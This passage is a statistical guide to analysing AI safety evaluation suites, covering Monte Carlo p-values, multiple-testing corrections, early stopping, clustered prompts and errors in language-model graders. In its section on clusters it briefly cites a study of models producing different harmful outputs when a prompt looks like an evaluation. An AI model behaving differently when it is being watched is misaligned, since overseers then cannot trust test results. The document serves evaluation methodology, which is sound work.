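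A test can also be undecided because the team has taken too few draws. If the interval for its p-value runs from 0.001 to 0.2, the evidence could be strong or negligible, so it would be wrong to call the result borderline. A test can also be undecided because of the other tests in the suite. After 5,000 draws, the first test has an upper end of about 0.0054. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, run on exact p-values, would reject this test even if its p-value were that high. But the team can't certify the rejection yet, because 0.0054 is above the first critical value and too few of the other upper ends are low enough to allow a higher one. More draws for the other tests could lower their upper ends enough to certify it.

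A safety report should therefore name each undecided test and give its interval, rather than only count them. It should also state the correction, α, ε and the number of draws. Gandy and Hahn recommend reporting every multiple-testing result as three sets with an error bound, and this takes little extra space. For the ten-test suite with Holm and 100,000 draws, the report would list one certified regression, eight certified non-rejections and one undecided test with its interval. The eight non-rejections should not appear under a heading like "no regression", since the tests may have been too small to detect one.

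How a team should treat an undecided test depends on what a rejection would mean. If a rejection flags a possible regression, the team should investigate the undecided tests too, at least when that takes only a few hours, which in effect means acting on A⁺. If a rejection supports a safety claim, for example that a new training method has reduced harmful outputs, the team should act on A⁻ and not make the claim for undecided tests. The team should write this rule down before it sees the results, as with the choice of guarantee.

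If a team needs a yes or no for every test, it can apply the correction to the sampled p-values and mark the affected decisions as uncertified. In *MMCTest*, Gandy and Hahn tried this in simulations based on data for 9,335 yeast genes, treating p-values from a million permutations each as exact. The plain method, with 10,000 draws per test, made about 21 wrong decisions on average, and the output did not identify them. *MMCTest* used at most the same total number of draws, concentrated on the undecided tests, and left about 32 undecided. Forcing a decision on those gave about 3 errors. The forced answers are therefore usually right, but the guarantee no longer covers them. Gandy and Hahn advise using them only when a complete list is necessary.

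## How many null draws are needed and when to stop

More null draws let a team reach a decision on more tests, but each draw takes compute. If the number of draws per test is fixed in advance, it must meet a minimum that grows with the size of the suite. A team can often use far fewer draws by deciding when to stop as the results come in, but not every multiple-testing correction keeps its error guarantee under this approach.

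### The minimum for a single rejection

With B null draws, the smallest possible sampled p-value is 1/(1 + B), which occurs when none of the draws is extreme, meaning at least as extreme as the observed statistic. If only one hypothesis in a suite of m stands out, Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg all compare its p-value with α/m. The team can therefore reject it only if

1/(1 + B) ≤ α/m, or equivalently B ≥ m/α − 1.

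The team doesn't know in advance how many hypotheses it will reject, so a fixed number of draws per test, B, has to be large enough for the case where it rejects only one. The whole suite then needs at least m(m/α − 1) draws, which Fischer and colleagues approximate as m²/α, so doubling the number of tests quadruples the total. At α = 0.05, a suite of ten tests needs 199 draws per test, and a suite of 200 needs 3,999 per test, or about 800,000 in all.

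If the draws are permutations of a few hundred stored verdicts, a computer can make 800,000 of them in seconds. If each draw again takes 500 fresh outputs from a reference model, the suite needs about 400 million outputs. The team can cut this to about 2 million if all 200 tests use the same prompts, because one set of 500 outputs then provides a null draw for every test. Sharing draws makes the p-values dependent. Holm's procedure remains valid under this dependence, but the proofs for Benjamini-Hochberg with early stopping, described below, assume separate draws for each test.

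At the minimum B, a single extreme draw prevents rejection. More draws help, but not steadily, as *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) explains. Suppose the hypothesis that stands out in the suite of 200 has an exact p-value of 0.0001. With 3,999 draws, the team rejects it in 67% of runs. With 7,998 draws, this falls to 45%, because one extreme draw still prevents rejection and the team has twice as many chances of getting one. One more draw raises it to 81%, because the team can now reject the hypothesis even with one extreme draw, since 2/8,000 equals the critical value of 0.00025. For a single test, the paper recommends choosing B so that (B + 1)α is a whole number. In a suite, α/m takes the place of α.

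In genetics, a common rule of thumb is to make 10 or 100 times as many draws per test as there are tests. *Adaptive Monte Carlo Multiple Testing via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhang, Zou and Tse, 2019) justifies the higher figure by the relative error of a sampled p-value, which is about 1/√(Bp*) for B draws and a true p-value of p*. An error of 10% therefore requires 100/p* draws, or 400,000 for a p-value at the critical value of 0.00025.

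### Stopping after h extreme draws

Most of these draws are wasted. If a team plans 1,000 draws for a single test at level 0.05 and 50 of the first 100 are extreme, the final p-value will be at least 51/1,001. That is above 0.05, so the other 900 draws can't change the decision.

Julian Besag and Peter Clifford published a rule in 1991 that stops even sooner. The team chooses a number h, such as 10, and a maximum number of draws, B. It samples until h draws have been extreme or it has made B draws. If the h-th extreme draw is the n-th draw overall, the p-value is h/n. If the team reaches B draws first, it uses the ordinary formula, (1 + L)/(1 + B).

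This argument for why h/n is a valid p-value ignores the maximum number of draws. h/n is at most x exactly when fewer than h of the first k draws are extreme, where k + 1 is h/x rounded up to a whole number. Under a true null hypothesis, each possible number of extreme draws from 0 to k is equally likely, so the probability that h/n is at most x is h/(k + 1), which is at most x.

Under this rule, a test with h = 10 and a maximum of 9,999 draws takes about 79 draws on average when the null hypothesis is true. When the effect is strong, extreme draws are so rare that the team has to continue to the maximum.

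Fischer and colleagues remove this limitation with a version that is valid whenever the team stops. After t draws, L of them extreme, the least favourable possibility is that every later draw will be extreme. The h-th extreme draw would then be number t + h − L, so the team can report

h/(t + h − L).

This p-value is also valid, because it is at least as large as the one from the original rule, which has no maximum. The quantity t − L is the number of draws that were not extreme, so each such draw lowers the p-value and an extreme draw leaves it unchanged. The team stops for futility after h extreme draws and can stop for rejection as soon as the p-value is small enough.

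The team must choose h, the number of extreme draws at which sampling stops, before it starts drawing. Stoepker and Castro describe an analyst who plans 1,000 draws at level 0.05 and sees no extreme draw among the first 30. With h = 1, the p-value is 1/31, or 0.032, and the analyst can reject. With h = 10, it is 0.25, and the analyst needs at least 190 draws to reject. But the larger h gives more power. If the exact p-value is 0.01, a test with h = 1 rejects in 83% of runs and a test with h = 10 rejects in nearly all of them. Fischer and colleagues found that h = 10 worked well in a wide range of settings.

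### A suite of 1,000 tests

Fischer and colleagues consider 1,000 tests with Benjamini-Hochberg at α = 0.1 and h = 10. With a fixed number of draws, each test would need at least 9,999. If no null draw is extreme in any test, every p-value is 10/100, or 0.1, after 90 draws. This equals the critical value for the largest p-value, so the team can reject all 1,000 hypotheses and stop.

If only 100 of the tests have no extreme draws, their p-values reach 0.01 after 990 draws, which is the critical value at rank 100, so the team rejects them. By draw 999, every other test has either had ten extreme draws or reached a p-value of at most 0.01, so sampling ends. The number of draws per test depends on the share of strong effects, not on the size of the suite. With a million tests and the same 10%, the team still needs fewer than 1,000 draws per test, while a fixed number of draws per test would have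 to be about 10 million.

Holm's procedure gains less. Its first critical value is α/m however many effects are strong, so even if no draw is extreme in any of the 1,000 tests, the team needs 99,990 draws per test with h = 10, or 9,999 with h = 1. Holm's procedure still saves draws on tests that stop for futility. If one effect is strong and the other 999 null hypotheses are true, the test of the strong effect takes 99,990 draws and the others average about 100 each. The total is about 200,000 draws, compared with 10 million using the smallest fixed number of draws per test.

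Suppose the team applies Benjamini-Hochberg to the suite of 200 tests at α = 0.05, and 20 regressions are so clear that none of their null draws is extreme. With h = 10, the whole suite takes about 51,000 draws. At 500 model outputs per draw, that is 26 million outputs instead of 400 million. With h = 1, the suite takes about 2.5 million outputs, and this saving may justify the loss of power when outputs are expensive.

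### Betting on the next draw

*Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) derives the formula h/(t + h − L) as one case of a more general method. The method uses the same betting argument as Lai's intervals, but with different odds. If the null hypothesis is true and L of the first t draws were extreme, the next draw is extreme with probability (1 + L)/(t + 2). The gambler bets on each draw at these odds, and the team can reject at level α if a stake of 1 ever grows to 1/α.

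The binomial mixture strategy has a parameter b, such as 0.9. After t draws, of which L are extreme, it rejects at level α if a binomial variable with t + 1 trials and success probability bα has probability at least b of exceeding L. In the example where none of the 1,000 tests has an extreme draw, the team can reject all the null hypotheses after 24 draws instead of 90.

Fischer and colleagues compared the two methods in simulated suites of 1,000 tests, 40% of them with real effects, using Benjamini-Hochberg at α = 0.1. Both methods had nearly the same power as 10,000 fixed draws per test but used only about 200 draws per test on average. Using a fixed 200 draws for every test gave much less power, because no test could get extra draws when they were useful.

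The methods differ in when they reject hypotheses. In one run, the formula with h = 10 gave 304 rejections, all at draw 328. If the team had stopped any earlier, it would have rejected nothing. The binomial mixture gave 305 rejections, more than half within 147 draws, but a few took thousands. It is the better choice if the team wants to start investigating regressions while sampling continues.

### Results on real data

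Fischer and colleagues also reanalysed a brain-imaging study with more than 150,000 tests. The original analysis used 1,000 draws per test and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at α = 0.01.

| Method | Hypotheses rejected | Average draws per test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of draws | 62.8% | 1,000 |
| h/(t + h − L) with h = 3 | 62.7% | 411 |
| Binomial mixture with b = 0.6 | 62.2% | 245 |
| h/(t + h − L) with h = 1 | 61.9% | 138 |

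With 1,000 draws, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so Benjamini-Hochberg at level 0.01 can reject nothing unless it rejects at least 10% of the hypotheses. The original study got rejections only because many effects happened to be strong.

The saving was much larger in a comparison of two kinds of fat tissue across 54,591 genes. A fixed number of draws, five times the number of tests divided by α, took three days and 14 hours and rejected 56.4% of the hypotheses. The formula with h = 15 took three and a half minutes and rejected 56.9%. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) uses the same approach, with a maximum number of draws, for analyses that repeat a test thousands of times.

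Both reanalyses rejected more than half of their hypotheses, which raises the critical values and makes early rejection easy. In a safety suite with only a few regressions, the savings in null draws would come mostly from tests that stop for futility.

### What early stopping does to error control

The ordinary sampled p-value is valid only if the team fixes B in advance. If a team recalculates (1 + L)/(1 + t) after every draw, stops as soon as it is at most 0.05, and is willing to keep drawing indefinitely, it will reject a true null hypothesis about 8% of the time. The p-values of Fischer and colleagues are valid at any stopping time, including one that depends on the results of other tests.

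Holm's procedure requires nothing more, because it allows any dependence between valid p-values. The team can stop each test whenever it likes, for example when the budget runs out or the other results look clear. The same argument applies to the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which controls the FDR.

Benjamini-Hochberg needs more care because its guarantee depends on how the p-values are related, and stopping early for rejection makes them negatively dependent even if the tests' data are independent. When other tests have small p-values, the critical value is higher, so a test can stop sooner and keep a larger p-value than it would have reached with more sampling. Fischer and colleagues prove that the FDR is still the same as it would be without early stopping for rejection. As sampling continues, p-values can only fall and the number of rejections can only rise, so a hypothesis that meets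 the critical value now will also meet it later, and the final list of rejections does not change.

Stopping for futility can change the list, since a test that stops might have reached a rejection later. Fischer and colleagues prove that the FDR guarantee still holds in two cases, both with separate null draws for each test:

- The exact p-values of the true null hypotheses are independent of each other and of the rest, and each test stops when its own count of extreme draws passes limits fixed in advance.
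- The exact p-values satisfy a slightly strengthened form of PRDS, the positive dependence condition for Benjamini-Hochberg, and the team uses h/(t + h − L) and stops for futility only after h extreme draws.

The proof for PRDS does not extend to other betting strategies because their p-values can depend on the order of the draws. Fischer and colleagues give an example with three draws. The sampled p-value is at most some small number x when the first draw is not extreme. It is at most a larger number y in those cases and also when the first draw is extreme but the next two are not. This additional case is very unlikely if p* is close to 1, so including it lowers the probability that p* is above 0.9 from 1% to 0.91%. Under PRDS, raising the limit on the sampled p-value from x to y could not lower this probability.

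This can't happen with h/(t + h − L), because whether the final p-value is at most x depends only on how many of a fixed number of draws are extreme, not on their order.

The FDR can stay within its bound even when the proof fails. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) points out that PRDS is sufficient but not necessary, and that Benjamini-Hochberg appears to work for many distributions that violate it. In simulations by Fischer and colleagues with correlations of up to 0.9 between tests, the binomial mixture kept the FDR below 6%, the bound for exact p-values when 60% of null hypotheses are true and α is 0.1. The binomial mixture's futility rule also depends on the other tests, so neither proof covers it, even for independent tests. A team that needs a proven guarantee should use h/(t + h − L).

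### Matching a fixed number of draws

The methods so far control error but don't guarantee the same rejections as any other calculation. Zhang and colleagues designed AMT to reproduce, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rejections that Benjamini-Hochberg would make after n draws for every test. They consider it unrealistic to aim for the rejections based on exact p-values, because that could require too many draws.

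AMT treats the suite as a bandit problem, which involves dividing a limited number of trials between options with unknown payoffs. For each test, it keeps an interval for the p-value that the test would have after all n draws. It starts with the highest Benjamini-Hochberg critical value and moves down as it finds more tests with p-values above the current one. It takes more draws only for tests whose intervals include the current critical value.

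If the full calculation keeps the FDR at or below m₀α/m, AMT keeps it at or below m₀α/m + δ. Under mild assumptions, AMT needs on the order of m√n draws, up to logarithmic factors, instead of mn. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method with the same matching guarantee can use substantially fewer draws.

AMT took 1.1 hours to test 404,164 genetic variants for an association with Parkinson's disease, using an average of 13,723 draws per test. The full calculation, with n set at about 40 million, would have taken an estimated two months. On four chromosomes, both methods were run with n = 250,000. They produced the same list of variants, and AMT was 17 to 39 times as fast.

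AMT reproduces the result of a fixed number of draws, n, but that result is still random because a second set of n draws could give a different list of rejections. In the brain-imaging comparison, AMT averaged 687 draws per test, more than the anytime-valid methods, and rejected 62.3% of the hypotheses.

### Matching the exact p-values

To certify the exact decisions, *MMCTest* draws only for tests that are still undecided and increases the batch size by 25% each round. Gandy and Hahn ran it on the yeast data with 9,335 tests, using Benjamini-Hochberg at α = 0.1.

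| Total draws | Tests still undecided |
|---|---|
| 24.5 million | 100 |
| 49.7 million | 50 |
| 159 million | 20 |
| 255 million | 10 |
| 12 billion | 5 |

The first 99% of decisions took about 2,600 draws per test, averaged over the suite. Reducing the number of undecided tests from ten to five took more than a billion draws for each test still undecided. A team that pays for model outputs should stop long before then.

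*QuickMMCTest* gives up the certificate to make better use of a small budget. It relies on Thompson sampling, which chooses between options by drawing random values from the current probability distribution for each. If L of the n draws for a hypothesis are extreme, the method represents the uncertainty about its p-value by a beta distribution with parameters 1 + L and 1 + n − L. It draws 1,000 complete sets of p-values from these distributions and applies the correction to each set. It then allocates many new draws to hypotheses that the correction rejects in about half of the sets, and few to those with the same decision in nearly all of them. At the end, it rejects each hypothesis that the correction rejected in more than half of the sets.

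In the simulated suite of 5,000 tests described earlier, Gandy and Hahn gave *QuickMMCTest* the same total budget as 1,000 fixed draws per test. Its Benjamini-Hochberg decisions differed from the exact ones for 2 hypotheses on average, compared with 32 for fixed sampling. With Holm, its decisions differed for about 40 hypotheses, compared with 88 for fixed sampling. Giving it ten times the budget reduced the 40 to about 3.

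Gandy and Hahn say that *QuickMMCTest* does not guarantee correct decisions. Its error rates stayed within their limits in the simulations, but its final rule can reject too easily. Suppose a test has a fixed critical value c and none of its draws is extreme. The rule then rejects after about 0.69/c draws, while a valid sampled p-value would need about 1/c. If the team fixed the number of draws at 0.69/c, it would reject a true null hypothesis with probability 1.44c instead of c. The method is therefore better suited to screening than to a published safety claim.

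P-value buckets, the overlapping ranges introduced earlier, put an upper limit on the number of draws, even in borderline cases. The team draws until a confidence interval for p* fits inside one bucket, and the probability of error is at most ε for each test. With buckets around 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, Gandy and colleagues calculate an average of 1,853 draws for a true null hypothesis, about twice the theoretical minimum. The average rises to 13,837 if half of the tests have p-values spread evenly below 0.05.

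Buckets suit thresholds that the team knows in advance, such as Bonferroni's. With Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg, a p-value's critical value depends on the other tests' p-values, so knowing its bucket may not be enough to decide whether to reject the hypothesis.

### Why the last decisions take so long

To decide whether p* is above or below a critical value c, a team needs a sampling error smaller than the distance between p* and c, so the number of draws needed grows with the inverse square of that distance. The average number of draws can be finite for any fixed p* other than c, but Hahn shows that it is infinite if p* varies across datasets and can fall anywhere near c. Each time the distance halves, p* is half as likely to be that close to c, but the test needs four times as many draws. Each closer range of distances therefore adds twice as much to the average as the one before, and the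 sum grows without limit.

Hahn proves that, with a constant threshold such as Bonferroni's, a team can certify all but two decisions in a finite expected number of draws. Halving a p-value's distance from the threshold quadruples the draws needed to certify its decision. But if the p-values are independent, the probability that three of them are all that close falls by a factor of eight, so the expected number of draws is finite. For two p-values, the probability falls only by a factor of four, which is not enough to make the expected number finite.

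For Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg, no method can guarantee even one certified decision in a finite expected number of draws. Suppose a suite of ten tests uses Benjamini-Hochberg at α = 0.05 and nine of the p-values lie between 0.045 and 0.05. The procedure rejects all ten hypotheses if the tenth p-value is at most 0.05, and none if it is larger. Such suites are rare, but every decision in them depends on comparing the tenth p-value with 0.05, which is enough to make the expected number of draws infinite.

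## Benchmark items that are not independent

More null draws bring a sampled p-value closer to p*, but p* itself can be wrong if the null draws treat related items as independent. In the earlier coin-flip example, two models disagreed on 20 of 200 items. Only the new model omitted the obstacle in 15 of those 20, and p* was 0.021. Suppose the 200 items are about 70 requests, most of them in three wordings. The new model's 15 omissions come from every wording of five requests. The old model's five come from two requests, three wordings of one and two of the other.

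The evidence is now seven requests that split 5 to 2. If each null draw swaps the models' names on whole requests, there are 2⁷ = 128 equally likely outcomes, and in 14 of them the new model is the offender at least 15 times. The p-value p* is therefore 14/128, or about 0.11. If a team swaps names item by item instead, more draws will bring its estimate closer to 0.021 rather than 0.11.

The two values come from tests of different hypotheses. Item-by-item swaps test whether the models behave identically on all 200 items, which is rarely true of two different models. A safety team usually wants to know whether the average failure rate on requests of this kind has changed. The averages can be equal even if each model does worse than the other on some requests, and a model that does worse on one wording of a request will probably do worse on its other wordings. Failures then occur in groups,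 so lopsided totals arise by chance more often than they would with independent coin flips.

Such groups, or clusters, include questions made from one template by changing its details, questions about one passage, translations of one question, and repeated outputs from one prompt.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

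ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²),

where σ_b² is the variance between cluster means and σ_w² the variance within clusters. It is also the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. In a cluster of k observations, the variance of the sum contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance. Compared with independent observations, the variance of the average is therefore larger by the factor

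1 + (k − 1)ρ,

which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of observations by it gives the effective sample size.

Suppose a team samples 10 outputs per prompt from an old model and a new one on 500 prompts, then subtracts the old model's verdicts from the new model's. If differences on the same prompt have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 5,000 differences then carry as much information as about 1,350 independent ones.

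The true standard error is then √3.7, or 1.92, times the one calculated by treating the 5,000 differences as independent. A one-sided test at 5% rejects when the average difference exceeds 1.645 calculated standard errors, which is only 0.86 true standard errors. If the null hypothesis is true, this happens about 20% of the time. Flipping the sign of each difference separately leads to the same error, because the null draws vary only as much as they would if the differences were independent.

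Now suppose the suite has 200 such tests, and the team applies Bonferroni at 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The threshold is 3.48 of the smaller standard errors, or 1.81 true ones, and a true null hypothesis exceeds it about 3.5% of the time. If all 200 null hypotheses are true, the team should expect about seven false rejections, where Bonferroni promises at most 0.05 on average. (With two-sided tests the two rates are 31% and 5.7%, and the expected number of false rejections is about 11.)

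So the dependence multiplies the error rate by 4 at the 5% level and by 140 at the corrected level. The same mistake in the standard error matters far more at the corrected level because the tail of the normal distribution falls so steeply. A stricter correction does not fix the problem of clustered items, and neither does switching to Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg, since both reject everything that Bonferroni rejects.

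### How correlated real items are

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the social sciences' standard treatment of clusters to language-model evaluation. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, compared standard errors with and without clustering on the company's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the unclustered one. The ratio was 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The MGSM ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28, which is close to the value in the example above, although it applies to one model's scores rather than to differences.

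Several later papers report ρ directly. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audits Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studies when models name individual people in their answers. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) derives about 45 questions from each of its industrial maintenance rules, and *GYROval* (2026) runs 225 short scenarios about cultural values 30 times each at temperature 0, where outputs hardly vary. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) runs AI systems with tools 64 times per question on the GAIA and FRAMES benchmarks.

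| Source | Cluster | Observations per cluster | ρ | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keough | prompt | 25 | 0.17 | 5.2 |
| *Who Gets Named* | prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | maintenance rule | 45 | 0.90 | 40 |
| *GYROval* | scenario | 30 | near 1 | 30 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, FRAMES | question | 64 | 0.50–0.74 | 32–47 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | question | 64 | 0.30–0.77 | 20–50 |

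Keough's 8,830 responses carried about as much information as 1,700 independent ones, so the original confidence intervals were less than half as wide as they should have been. The main findings still held when Keough tested them at the prompt level. On *DiagnosticIQ*, p-values from question-level tests were about a third of those from rule-level tests, and none of the four closest pairs of top models differed significantly at the rule level.

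Mustahsan and colleagues' paper is about this problem, but the standard error formula it prints wrongly treats all runs as independent. For GPT-5 on 50 FRAMES questions, that formula would give a margin of about 1.5 percentage points. They report 8.5 points, so they evidently calculated the margin from question averages. They also show that, for a fixed total number of runs, adding questions is better than repeating them. If the variance between questions (σ_b²) is five times the variance within questions (σ_w²), 100 questions with four runs each have a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions with 40 runs each.

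Clustering doesn't always matter. *JudgeSense* (2026) regrouped its items by source document or topic, and no conclusion changed. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public write the prompts, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that prompts were almost never reused. But a team should measure ρ on the quantity it tests. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), a model's scores on questions about the same paragraph had a ρ of about zero, but ρ rose to 0.064 when each score was replaced by a yes/no label for whether it was in the top tenth. A safety team that checks the correlation of harm scores and then tests pass/fail verdicts could miss correlation in the verdicts.

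### Clean results and missing counts

Clusters also weaken the evidence from a test with no harmful outputs. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If they were independent, a model with a harm rate of 1% would have a 0.5% chance of producing no harmful outputs. If they were 52 families of ten, and all the prompts in a family always got the same verdict, the chance would be 59%. Real prompts lie between these extremes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that any positive correlation ρ within clusters raises the chance of seeing no harmful outputs, and recommends modeling the dependence, for example with a beta-binomial distribution, rather than putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula.

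Developers rarely publish enough information to make the adjustment. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, for example, evaluators sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and on 4 prompts the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that this gives a rate per prompt (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%) but not the rate per response, which is what matters to users. In nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and no information about dependence.

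### Clustered standard errors for paired differences

When two models answer the same items, the team should analyse the differences between their scores. Let d_ic be the difference on item i in cluster c, d̄ the average difference and n the number of items. Miller's standard error for d̄ is

(1/n) · √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² ).

The inner sum adds the deviations within a cluster before squaring, so deviations in the same direction reinforce one another. The formula allows any correlation within a cluster, but the clusters must be independent. If each cluster is one prompt with equally many outputs, the team can average each prompt's outputs and treat the average as one observation.

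The relevant ρ is the one for the differences between the two models' scores. It is often smaller than the ρ for either model's scores because the same items tend to be hard for both models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that, for differences, the noise from sampling outputs is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the figures imply a ρ below about 0.2. The value of 0.3 in the worked example is therefore rather high for two similar models, but at 0.2 the suite of 200 would still produce about four false rejections. *Who Gets Named* points out that a design effect from raw scores would instead wrongly widen the interval for a comparison between models, because the shared prompts make that comparison more precise.

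A small ρ can still matter when clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) groups the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, into its 14 subjects. For nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard, the median ρ of the differences was 0.001 and the largest was 0.036. But with about 859 questions per subject, a ρ of 0.036 gives a design effect of 31.5. Accounting for clustering raised the number of gaps that the benchmark was too small to detect reliably from four of the nine to six.

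Clustering by subject is debatable. Anthropic recommends clustering on the unit of randomisation, which for a reading test is the passage. The 14 subjects are not a random sample, so clustering by subject makes sense mainly if the claim extends to subjects outside the benchmark. Kotawala treats the result as a sensitivity analysis, and the count ranged from five to nine under other groupings.

The origin of safety prompts usually suggests how to cluster them. Nadaf, for example, groups a prompt's paraphrases together with its outputs, which reduces 195 prompt identifiers to 75 clusters in one test. *SameFact* (2026), a safety benchmark built from matched pairs of prompts, calculates its intervals by resampling pairs, then repeats the calculation with its 43 template families as clusters.

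### Permuting whole clusters

The equivalent correction for a permutation test is to use the sign-flip test described earlier with one random sign for each cluster. This assumes that the clusters are independent and that, under the null hypothesis, each cluster's total difference between the models is distributed symmetrically around zero. Items within a cluster can depend on one another in any way. The symmetry is exact if the models are interchangeable within each cluster. If the null hypothesis is only that the models' averages are equal, the symmetry can fail, for example when the new model is slightly better on most requests and much worse on a few. The test is then approximate, and becomes more accurate as the number of clusters grows.

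Some comparisons are between items rather than models. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model refuses less often when a request is framed as fiction, and each template uses only one framing. The null draws should shuffle the framing labels among templates, so that all the items from a template get the same label. The templates must be interchangeable under the null hypothesis, which is easier to defend if they all have the same number of items.

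With few clusters, sign-flip p-values are coarse and can tie with critical values. The smallest possible one-sided p-value with G clusters is 1/2^G, so a team needs at least 12 clusters, all in favour of the same model, to reach Bonferroni's threshold for 200 tests.

Clustered standard errors avoid the coarseness but rely on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this approximation understates uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred data points. When clustering is strong, the relevant sample size is the number of clusters. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared how a base model and its instruction-tuned version changed their harmful outputs when a prompt looked like an evaluation. The comparison used 1,680 trials but only 20 item clusters. The p-value for the difference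 was 0.025 with clustered standard errors and 0.18 with a bootstrap that resampled clusters. The paper attributes the increase to a known problem with standard errors for rare events, and the difference had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples, so the effect may well be real. But a p-value that depends so much on the method should not be the basis for rejecting a hypothesis in a suite corrected for multiple testing.

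### Several models on the same questions

Miller's formulas compare two language models at a time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) proposes one statistical model for any number of them. Each score is the sum of an overall mean, a fixed effect for the language model, random effects for the cluster and the question, and noise. The evaluation team first tests whether all the language models are equal, then compares pairs with a correction such as Holm's.

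Mandujano Reyes applied this to six small models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Of the 15 paired comparisons, 5 were significant at 0.05 without correction and 3 with Holm's correction. Two of those three were also significant under the full statistical model, and the third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033. Leaving out the question effect raised the standard error of a difference from 0.0130 to 0.0157, because the analysis no longer took into account that the models had answered the same questions.

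The framework does not account for correlation between score differences within a cluster. Its cluster and question effects are the same for every language model, so they cancel when one model's score is subtracted from another's, leaving only independent noise, even for questions in the same cluster. Kotawala's results show that real differences can be correlated within subjects, when one model is particularly strong in some of them. Adding a random effect for each combination of model and cluster would allow for this correlation.

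*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that automates much of this analysis. The library calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole clusters, runs paired permutation tests, and applies the Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg correction to comparisons of all pairs of models. However, its permutation test flips signs item by item, so on clustered items it has the problem described at the start of this section. A team can avoid this by summing each model's scores within each cluster and entering each total as a single item. With 12 or fewer clusters, the library then goes through every sign pattern and gives the exact p-value.

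Chandrahas used the library to compare nine models on MMLU, an older version of MMLU-Pro. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. Only overall accuracies were public, so the analysis used artificial question-level scores and treated the models' results as independent samples. Chandrahas calls three an upper bound because a paired test would have more power. That would be right if the questions were independent, but if the differences are clustered, more than three gaps could be non-significant.

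## Verdicts from a language-model grader

Clustered items can distort a p-value even when every verdict is correct. But in many safety evaluations, another language model decides which outputs are harmful, and it makes mistakes.

Two numbers describe a pass/fail grader. The catch rate s is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and the false-flag rate f is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If a share θ of a model's outputs is really harmful, the share that the grader flags is, on average,

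f + (s − f)θ.

The difference s − f, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to harm.

### Errors that are equal for both models

If s and f are the same for two models and the grader errs independently on each output, equal harm rates lead to equal graded rates. A test of whether the rates are equal therefore stays valid, and so do the multiple-testing corrections that rely on it.

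Grading errors reduce the test's power, because the gap between graded rates is only s − f times the real gap and false flags add noise. If the real harm rates are 5% and 7%, with 2,000 outputs from each model, the expected gap is 2.7 standard errors with perfect verdicts and 1.9 with s = 90% and f = 4%. The team would need about twice as many outputs to recover the lost power.

### Errors that differ between models

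Now suppose both models cause harm in 5% of outputs and the grader catches 90% of it. It wrongly flags 2% of the old model's harmless outputs but 4% of the new model's, perhaps because the new model discusses the danger at length before it refuses. The graded rates are

- old model: 0.90 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 6.4%
- new model: 0.90 × 5% + 0.04 × 95% = 8.3%.

With 2,000 outputs from each model, the expected gap is about 2.3 standard errors, and a one-sided test at the 0.05 level flags the new model as worse about 74% of the time. With 20,000 outputs each, the gap is about 7.3 standard errors. The gap appears even though the real rates are equal, because the test compares the graded rates, which differ.

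As with clustered items, more null draws don't help, and a stricter correction stops helping once there are enough outputs. At Bonferroni's threshold for 200 tests, the team still finds the new model worse about 12% of the time with 2,000 outputs per model and almost always with 20,000.

### A harm rate against a fixed limit

When a developer compares one model with a fixed limit, no second model's errors can cancel the grader's bias. If the limit is 1% and the grader's false-positive rate f is 2%, a model that never causes harm still has a graded harm rate of 2% and will almost never pass a large test.

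Missing harmful outputs is a more dangerous mistake than flagging harmless ones. If a grader catches half of the harmful outputs and never flags a harmless one, a model with a real harm rate of 1.5% will have a graded rate of 0.75%. With 10,000 outputs, a binomial test at the 0.05 level would clear this model about 84% of the time.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, solve this by moving the limit. A real rate of at least ℓ is equivalent to a graded rate of at least ℓ′ = f + (s − f)ℓ. Since s and f have to be estimated from outputs that people have labelled, the test at the 5% level clears the model only if its graded rate is below

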